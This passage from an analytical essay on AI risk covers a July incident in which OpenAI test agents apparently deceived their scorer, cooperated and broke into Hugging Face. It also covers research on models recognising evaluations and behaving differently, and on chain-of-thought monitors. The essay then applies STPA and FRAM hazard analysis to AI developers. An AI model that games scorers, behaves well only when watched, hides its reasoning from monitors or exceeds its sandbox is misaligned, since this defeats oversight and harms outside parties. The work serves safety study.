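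The agents kept going for days after they had the flags, but only because they did not expect the flags to be enough. To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could put agents in a sealed copy of the same situation and tell some of them that they had already passed. If those agents stopped, their aims probably came from the test. If they kept collecting passwords, the simpler explanation would be harder to defend.

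### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

In their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of each view. They distinguish alignment, which means changing a model to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which means limits and checks outside the model. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, so it was mainly a security failure. But they don't consider control solved, because they expect agents to get better at evading it. They think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

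They also disagree with people who regard any rogue agent as a potential catastrophe, a view they think comes from assuming that such agents bring an endless list of risks. They would identify particular risks and defend against each one. Their most urgent example is cyber attacks, which agents can carry out without human help. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but a list can leave out risks that people don't yet recognize as serious. By their own account, the urgency of cyber attacks became clear only over the past few months.

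They admit they were overconfident about companies' precautions, and they also say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. The second admission is more serious than it sounds, because their 2025 essay relied on organisations being slow to trust AI with important work. That caution doesn't protect an organisation from another company's tests. OpenAI had not deployed the research model, and Hugging Face never decided to trust it.

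They also say they underplayed what they call jaggedness, the unevenness of AI abilities. A model can be mediocre at most office work but excellent at finding software flaws, so AI's slow spread through the economy is a poor guide to how soon it becomes dangerous in one field.

Their view that AI's dangers will become apparent gradually is reassuring only if companies act on the early signs. OpenAI had smaller failures in May, June and early July, but it did not make good use of the time before the attack.

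An essay in Breakthrough Journal is more sceptical. Its two authors, who have mostly written about environmental risks and claim no special knowledge of AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured sandbox, with the company's usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and say that every high-profile incident has happened under similar conditions.

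Their account of the causes largely agrees with OpenAI's. But explaining a behaviour afterwards is different from being able to predict it, and OpenAI reviewed how the training had encouraged the cheating only after the attack. The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring than they intend, because companies try to fly prototypes where a crash would hurt nobody on the ground, while the agents in this test attacked another company.

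### Can models tell when they are being tested?

The agents in July knew they were taking a test and acted on that knowledge, so in a literal sense the fifth condition failed. But the knowledge made them behave worse, which left assessors plenty of evidence. Assessors should worry more about a model that behaves well when it recognises a test and badly when it doesn't.

Researchers have measured the first half of this, whether models can recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92. But the question itself suggested that a record might be a test, so the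 result shows how well models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted.

Others have looked at whether models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model had done so in about 13 per cent of conversations in one set of automatic tests. In January 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, found no extreme misbehaviour in early trials of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the trials were weak evidence either way.

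Recognising a test also affects how a model behaves. In a 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, additional training cut the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers removed such mentions from its written reasoning, it took covert actions more often, so part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

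To see how much this matters, suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in a share m of the rest. The assessors will observe misbehaviour in

(1 − r) × m

of their tests. If r is 90 per cent and m is 5 per cent, they will see a rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the rate in real use. If they see no misbehaviour at all, the tests that the model recognised count for nothing. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests would normally put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but here only 300 of them count, so the limit is 1 per cent.

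Assessors who know r can make up for this by running ten times as many tests, so the difference is one of degree. If r is 100 per cent, no number of tests will help, and the difference is one of kind. Going by the published figures, models seem to be somewhere in between, but nobody can measure r directly. Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses the tests it recognises without saying so. Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test, which might make them behave better in real use too. And many of the tests behind the figures look artificial, so more realistic ones might lower r considerably.

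### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known product that could detect when it was being tested. For them, r was close to 100 per cent in the laboratory and zero on the road. According to American prosecutors, engineers realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well, so they wrote software to detect the test instead.

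In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new models until it gave a proper explanation. The software was in about 11 million cars. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

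People could find out exactly how the cars cheated because engineers had written the rule. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis showing that the software compared the distance a car had covered with the distance it would have covered in an official test. Nobody can look up a rule like that in a language model. Anthropic's researchers did find patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal computations that were linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more in some trials when they suppressed them. Looking for such patterns is a promising substitute for reading the code, but the researchers could not be sure they had found them all.

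Deception is in some ways easier to assess when no person designed it. Volkswagen wanted its deception to last and misled regulators to protect it. OpenAI had commercial reasons to play down its agents' conduct, but it also wanted to know what had gone wrong, and it gave outside researchers over a thousand unedited records. Nobody had designed the agents' cheating to escape notice, and much of it was clumsy.

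It also removes a protection. An honest car company would not have written the software, and the threat of prison discourages dishonest ones. But an honest AI developer may produce a model that behaves differently in tests without anyone intending it, and it may happen again with the next model. Laws against fraud won't prevent that, but laws that make developers pay for the harm might, because they give even honest developers a reason to look for the problem.

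### Does "strategic" need intent?

The claim that AI may act strategically need not assume that a machine can intend anything, since people often describe strategies without assuming intent. Biologists say that a cuckoo's strategy is to lay eggs resembling those of its host, though no cuckoo planned it. American emissions rules similarly define a defeat device mainly by its effect, which is to make emission controls less effective in normal driving. Regulators could therefore conclude that Volkswagen's cars had one without proving what its engineers were thinking.

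A useful definition for safety is that a system acts strategically if it chooses its actions based on its information about an observer and changes them when that information changes. Volkswagen's cars would not qualify, because their software matched a fixed pattern and could not have adapted to a new test, so the strategy belonged to the engineers. The Morris worm would not qualify either, since its copies followed rules that Morris had written in advance.

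The agents in July do seem to meet the definition. The best evidence is that they went to great lengths to satisfy a check because they had read about it in a paper, even though OpenAI was not using it. A fixed habit of cheating would not have produced behaviour that fitted the paper so closely. This is compatible with Breakthrough Journal's point about volition, because the definition does not depend on where an aim came from or whether the agents experienced anything.

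Intent matters for assigning blame and for predicting what a system will do once it has what it was trained to seek, but it matters much less for designing a barrier. A second person in the Germanwings cockpit would have made it harder for the co-pilot to crash the aircraft, whatever his reasons. Similarly, the agents would have found it harder to cooperate if their sandbox had no shared server, whether they had aims of their own or were only pursuing a score.

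Measuring the product in ordinary use, the method that exposed Volkswagen, also works for AI if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can compare the model's conduct in samples of real conversations with its conduct in tests. The fifth condition is harder to meet for such a model than for a car, but on present evidence the difference is one of degree. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records to check, and measuring ordinary use would not help with a harm that only has to happen once. In those cases, a model that reliably recognised its tests would differ from a car in kind.

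For now, assessors depend heavily on models writing down what they are doing. The agents in July openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer in their chains of thought, and OpenAI says monitors reading these would have caught them. Wijk and colleagues suggest the agents may have been this open partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought. If a developer punished a model for writing about cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing about it, and monitors would then have much less evidence.

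## Applying established safety methods to an AI developer

For several weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the tests continued. Safety engineers have methods for finding such weaknesses in an organisation before an accident exposes them. Many of them think these methods would work for AI if applied to the whole company and not only to the model. In June, a month before the attack, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied them in this way to an imaginary AI developer.

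### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Its right wheels touched the runway about nine seconds before its left ones. Reverse thrust and the spoilers help slow the aircraft, but the software kept them off until it detected a landing, so that pilots could not use them by accident in flight. It did not detect one until the left wheels touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. No part had broken, and the software had worked as designed.

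An engineer using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis would have asked what might happen if a wheel sensor failed, but the sensors worked. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software in dangerous systems for decades, thinks that in most software accidents, as in this one, the software meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong for the situation. Testing the software against those requirements doesn't reveal the mistake.

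In the early 2000s, Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control, in which someone or something that should keep a process within safe limits fails to, often because of a wrong picture of the process. The Airbus software, for example, wrongly treated the aircraft as still in the air. She concludes that methods for finding broken parts suit older and simpler machines, while a method based on control can handle software, people and whole companies.

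Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give her some support. They say that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements, and that the mistakes were in the requirements or in earlier work such as the hazard analysis. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Two crashes killed 346 people.

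Leveson also rejects attempts to put a probability on accidents. Her stronger objection is that such estimates usually count only random breakdowns and treat them as independent. Her other argument is that in nearly every one of the hundreds of accident reports she has read, somebody had calculated that the accident would not happen. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because correct estimates can produce the same pattern. If engineers correctly estimate that each of 10,000 factories has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, about ten will have one, and all ten reports will include a reassuring estimate.

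### What safety engineers want AI developers to do

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has drawn lessons for AI from Leveson's work. The main one is that designers can't make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone, because safety also depends on the people who use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it. For example, a tool that ranks benefit claims by fraud risk may be fairly accurate and still do harm if staff have no authority to overrule it.

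*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York, applies similar thinking to safety cases. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI leave out most of the work that a safety case normally involves. A typical AI safety case argues, just before release, that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. But an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its test flights.

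Feakins, Habli and Morgan want developers to manage hazards from before training until they retire the model. For instance, managers might have to decide whether to build a model that performs better but whose written reasoning people can no longer follow. Staff would keep a log of hazards and what they had done about each, and a named person would accept whatever risk remained. The research on open-weight models supports starting that early. The safeguard that lasted best was one that developers applied before training, so a developer that first thinks about safety at release is too late to use it.

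They also object to safety cases that consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale. A developer that ignored smaller cases would lose the early warnings that the sixth condition depends on.

But they concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For example, they doubt that engineers could use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a program behaves, on something so complex. Severity is also hard to quantify. If a risk assessor multiplies probability by severity and treats human extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. British safety law avoids this calculation. Its test is whether the cost of reducing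 a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Their worked example sketches an argument for two hazards: a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its aims. They built it from published research rather than a developer's records, so it shows how to lay out an argument but not whether a real one would withstand scrutiny. The CSIRO group thinks classical safety cases fall short for AI, but it also wants documents that developers keep updating. The two groups disagree more about what safety engineering already is than about what developers should do.

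Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the developer of a general-purpose AI model can follow the usual process for building a critical system. They list eight steps: describing the system's surroundings, stating its purpose, identifying hazards, setting safety requirements, checking that these address every hazard, designing the system, verifying the design and the finished product, and writing the safety case. The developer doesn't know where people will use the model, so the first five steps fall to the companies that build on it. Nobody understands a trained network well enough to do the next two, design and verification, in the usual way. That leaves the developer with only the safety case, which depends on the other seven steps.

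In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call aligning opaque models intractable and say that engineers should pursue safe use of AI instead of safe AI. "Intractable" is a strong word, since training by Apollo and OpenAI greatly reduced covert actions in tests, although the model recognised that it was being tested in some cases. But an engineer needs to know that the improvement will last in use, which is harder to establish than the improvement itself.

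An AI developer can avoid part of this difficulty when it uses its own agents to write its own software. It knows the surroundings, the staff and the purpose, so it can carry out the first five steps itself.

### How STPA works

Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, from Leveson's theory. Suppose an online shoe shop has an AI agent that answers customers and can refund orders of up to £200.

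The analysts begin by agreeing on losses, the outcomes they are trying to prevent. The shop might pay money it doesn't owe, a customer might not get money the shop owes them, or a stranger might learn a customer's address. The analysts then list hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances. This definition is narrower than the ISO/IEC one. Here, the hazards might be that refunds go out for orders nobody has returned, that they go out faster than anyone can check them, and that the agent can open the records of customers it isn't serving. Each hazard implies a rule. For the last one, the rule is that the agent may open only the current customer's record.

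The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The refund manager sets the agent's spending limit, can switch the agent off, and gets a report every evening. The agent sends refund instructions to the payment system and can read the warehouse's list of returned parcels. Both the manager and the agent have a picture of what they control, which Leveson calls a process model. The agent's process model includes whether the shoes have come back.

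The analysts then take each control action in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- **Not taking the action.** A customer returns the shoes, and the agent doesn't issue a refund.
- **Taking it.** The agent issues a refund while the customer is still wearing the shoes.
- **Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The agent issues a refund before the warehouse opens the parcel, which turns out to contain a brick.
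- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long.** A refund happens all at once, but the manager might raise the agent's limit for a Christmas sale and forget to lower it until March.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The agent might have the right information and still decide badly, for example because a customer claims that a manager has approved the refund. The warehouse might have scanned the wrong label and given the agent false information. The agent might cancel a refund, but the message might never reach the payment system or might arrive after the bank has sent the money. The analysts use these loss scenarios to write requirements, for example that the payment system must reject any refund that doesn't match a returned parcel, exceeds the price of the order or repeats an earlier refund.

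### Why the analysis starts with losses

Customers could word a false claim in more ways than anybody could list, but a false claim can cost the shop money only if the agent issues a refund. A rule in the payment system therefore works even against wordings that nobody has imagined. If the diagram has seven control actions, the analysts have 28 combinations to consider (7 × 4), however many messages customers can write.

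The diagram also shows problems of timing. Suppose someone finds wording that gets an £80 refund without returning any shoes and posts it online, and 50 people an hour use it. The manager might not find out for 24 hours, by which time the shop would have lost 50 × £80 × 24 = £96,000. An analyst can see this danger without knowing the wording, because the manager relies on a daily report to know when to switch off the agent. If the payment system stopped all refunds once they reached £1,000 in an hour, a person could investigate before the shop lost more.

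The method depends on a good list of losses. If nobody lists unfair treatment, the analysts will probably not ask whether the agent gives refunds more readily to people who write fluent English. Thomas Midgley, who helped invent CFCs, would not have listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible loss.

The number of questions is also less reassuring when an action is broad. Answering a customer is a control action too, so the analysts would have to consider when an answer could be harmful. The agent might advise someone to dry wet shoes in the oven, reveal another customer's order or give bad advice to somebody who mentions feeling suicidal. "Answer the customer" is one line in the diagram, but it can cover almost any harm that words can do. STPA therefore works best on agents with a few narrow powers.

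### Three methods and an imaginary AI company

Carlucci and colleagues studied agents that write code inside the company that developed them. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the changes that AI makes, in time to prevent serious harm. They had no access to any company, so they worked from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports, and laws such as California's SB 53. They assumed that the company in their analysis already monitored its agents, restricted what they could do and had people review their code.

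They rejected fault trees and similar methods because these concentrate on failures of single parts. They also decided against estimating probabilities. There is no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to cause one. This fits the concession by Feakins, Habli and Morgan. They used STPA and two related methods instead:

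| Method | What the analysts ask | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Do the plans say who controls what? | About 50 gaps in the published plans |
| STPA | Which control actions could be unsafe, and why? | 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of loss scenario |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Could ordinary variations add up to harm when nothing has failed? | Four ways in which good safeguards could weaken |

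#### Gaps in the published plans

Engineers normally use STECA on an early description of a planned system. AI developers do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from public documents. The documents did not name anyone responsible for four important tasks: keeping the rules on agents' access up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing a model, and reporting incidents to the authorities.

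The paper also says that the documents give somebody the power to widen a model's use before an audit is complete, but give nobody the power to narrow it. This is slightly overstated, because the paper's own table includes an executive safety officer who can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But the table does not name anyone who can withdraw a model that staff are already using.

They acknowledge that a company may have put somebody in charge of a task without saying so publicly. Combining several companies' documents can also hide gaps, because a task assigned at only one company would look assigned at all of them.

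#### Unsafe actions

The STPA used a simple diagram in which a safety team, a software engineer and an AI agent controlled one another or the company's code. The diagram had seven control actions, including shutting down the agent, changing its permissions and writing code. One of the 22 unsafe actions was the safety team shutting down the agent only after it had done the damage.

This could happen if the warning reached the team late, or if the team understood the warning and then waited for approval. In the published material, a person typically looked at a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the agent had finished. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. The proposed remedy is to slow down the agent or hold back its output until the checks have caught up.

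Other entries are too broad to be of much use. One unsafe action, that the agent writes code with security flaws or other harmful content, covers most of software security. None of the 22 unsafe actions is of the fourth type, stopping too soon or continuing too long, though another analyst might have put a temporary permission that nobody withdrew under that heading.

#### Ordinary work

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM for accidents that grow out of normal work. Its users describe a system as a set of interdependent activities and look for ways small variations could combine. Carlucci and colleagues found four such ways.

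Most importantly, safeguards may weaken together. Over several months, staff might allow more exceptions to the access rules, delete alarms that always seem to be false, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is sensible on its own, but they all come from the same pressure to work faster. If reviewers can carefully check 200 code changes a day, and agents go from submitting 150 a day to 600, each change gets a third of the time it needs. If the other safeguards weaken at the same time, the danger multiplies, as it did with the three safeguards in the first section.

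Protection can also drop suddenly when the company changes to a new model, because staff set up the monitoring for the old one. A slower problem is that the agent's code becomes the standard for reviewing and testing its later code, so its habitual mistakes start to look normal. The fourth problem is that reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and may end up checking that the code fits the explanation. Reading the code first might be an easy remedy, though the paper does not test this.

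### What the authors had to adapt, and what they admit

STECA and STPA needed no changes, according to the authors. FRAM needed a change because it normally assumes that machines' behavior varies little, whereas AI agents' behavior varies a great deal.

The researchers who applied FRAM acknowledge several limits. Other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. The researchers did not rank their findings by likelihood or severity because they had no data on how often things go wrong, and they say estimates from public documents would have given a false impression of precision. They do not claim that any of the problems exist at a real company. FRAM also works best when analysts watch people at work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen.

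FRAM's most serious limit for AI is that it assumes everyone involved is doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid the safeguards. Analysts can include such an agent in STPA, where loss scenarios have included false feedback and an agent that acts quickly when it detects that someone is shutting it down. But listing a scenario does not establish whether a particular model would behave that way.

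They also used a language model to suggest about 250 loss scenarios for STPA and another copy to sort them into types. They checked the results, but say that using the model may have affected which scenarios they considered.

### An earlier adaptation

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had already applied STPA to three AI systems. One warned doctors of blood infections in premature babies, one adjusted insulin doses, and one turned text into pictures that video makers used for storyboards. Rismani's team had much better access than Carlucci and colleagues. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the picture generator she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

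They changed more of the method, especially at the start. The usual losses, such as death and property damage, did not cover what could go wrong with the picture generator, so they added others, such as loss of diversity in what artists produce. They also found that the AI's place in the control diagram could change. A doctor can ignore the AI's infection warning, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the AI in effect controls the doctor. Finally, they added loss scenarios in which a model's abilities change after an update and the safeguards are not adjusted to match. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem with FRAM.

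The analysis of the picture generator had to deal with open-ended use. A boundary around "use" of the website proved too vague to work out who could control which hazard, so the analysis covered producing and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. In that process, the artist chooses the prompt, filters check it and somebody decides whether to publish. As in the bidding pilot, narrowing the use made the analysis possible but left out everything else people do with the website.

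This may explain why Carlucci and colleagues needed fewer changes. They considered a single use and counted only losses to the developer, such as stolen secrets, lost revenue or loss of control over its own code. Rismani and colleagues had to decide whose losses counted, which is harder and more contentious. They also found that the results depend heavily on the analyst, and suggest having several people do the analysis and compare results. None of the systems they studied was an agent that could carry out long tasks by itself.

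### Finding hazards and finding enough of them

Together, the two studies make a good case that analysts can apply these methods to AI and find problems that a capability test would miss, such as nobody being in charge of pausing a model. This counts against the idea that safety engineering is of no use for general-purpose AI. However, an analysis can identify many sensible concerns and still miss the one that causes an accident.

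The July attack is a rough check on the study's findings, which were made before it. Some fit the attack well, such as the danger of acting too late on a warning. The study had also noted, from a company's own report, that models might find channels nobody was monitoring. But general warnings about acting late would fit many accidents, and it is easier to see the match afterwards.

The analysis's omissions are more informative. The STPA diagram had only one AI agent in it, so it could not show agents recruiting one another. The study covered everyday coding, not tests of hacking ability, and it assumed a good deal of monitoring, which OpenAI did not have on the tests in question. It also did not count harm to another company as a loss in its own right, so the break-in at Hugging Face would have appeared only as damage to OpenAI's reputation or as legal trouble. The authors said they had chosen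 this boundary to keep the analysis manageable.

An analyst could have drawn the diagram differently, because STPA allows for a second agent and for losses to outsiders. More work of the same kind would have covered both. However, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which shares an author with the June study, also leaves out multi-agent systems and self-improving AI. The paper says it is an open question whether its framework would work for AI much more capable than today's, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

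#### What would show that the methods are enough

One way to test a safety method is to give analysts a company's documents from before an incident they haven't heard of, and see whether they identify the cause precisely enough for someone to have acted on it. According to Leveson, an American power industry institute once compared several methods this way on a nuclear plant design, and only the STPA team found the cause of a real event. Leveson developed STPA, so she has an interest in the result, and the comparison covered only one plant. AI developers have plenty of material for such a test. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its monitoring of coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months, and outsiders don't know what most of them were.

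Another test is to have two teams analyse the same company separately. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. If only 12 had been on both lists, the same calculation would give 100 hazards, and the teams would have missed 42.

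The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is more likely if they get ideas from the same language model. It also counts a trivial hazard the same as a deadly one. But it would measure how much results differ between analysts, as the Halden study did for human error, instead of only acknowledging that they differ.

The strongest evidence for these methods would be that companies that acted on the findings had fewer or less serious incidents over several generations of models than companies that didn't. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how long staff take to act on an alarm, how much code each reviewer has to check, and how many exceptions to the access rules are still in force. They want companies to publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. The auditor could then see safeguards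 weakening before an accident, which would not be possible with a safety case written once, before release.

Such figures would be much less reassuring if a model were adapting to the safeguards. Answering alarms quickly does little good if the model has learned not to set them off. A developer can use STPA to find that its safety depends on honest information from the agent, and that it needs another source, such as records the agent can't alter. In the refund example, the warehouse's list of returned parcels is such a source, because the agent can't physically put shoes in the warehouse. When an agent writes complex software, often only another AI model can check the work quickly enough, and neither STPA nor FRAM provides a way to establish that the second model is independent of the first.
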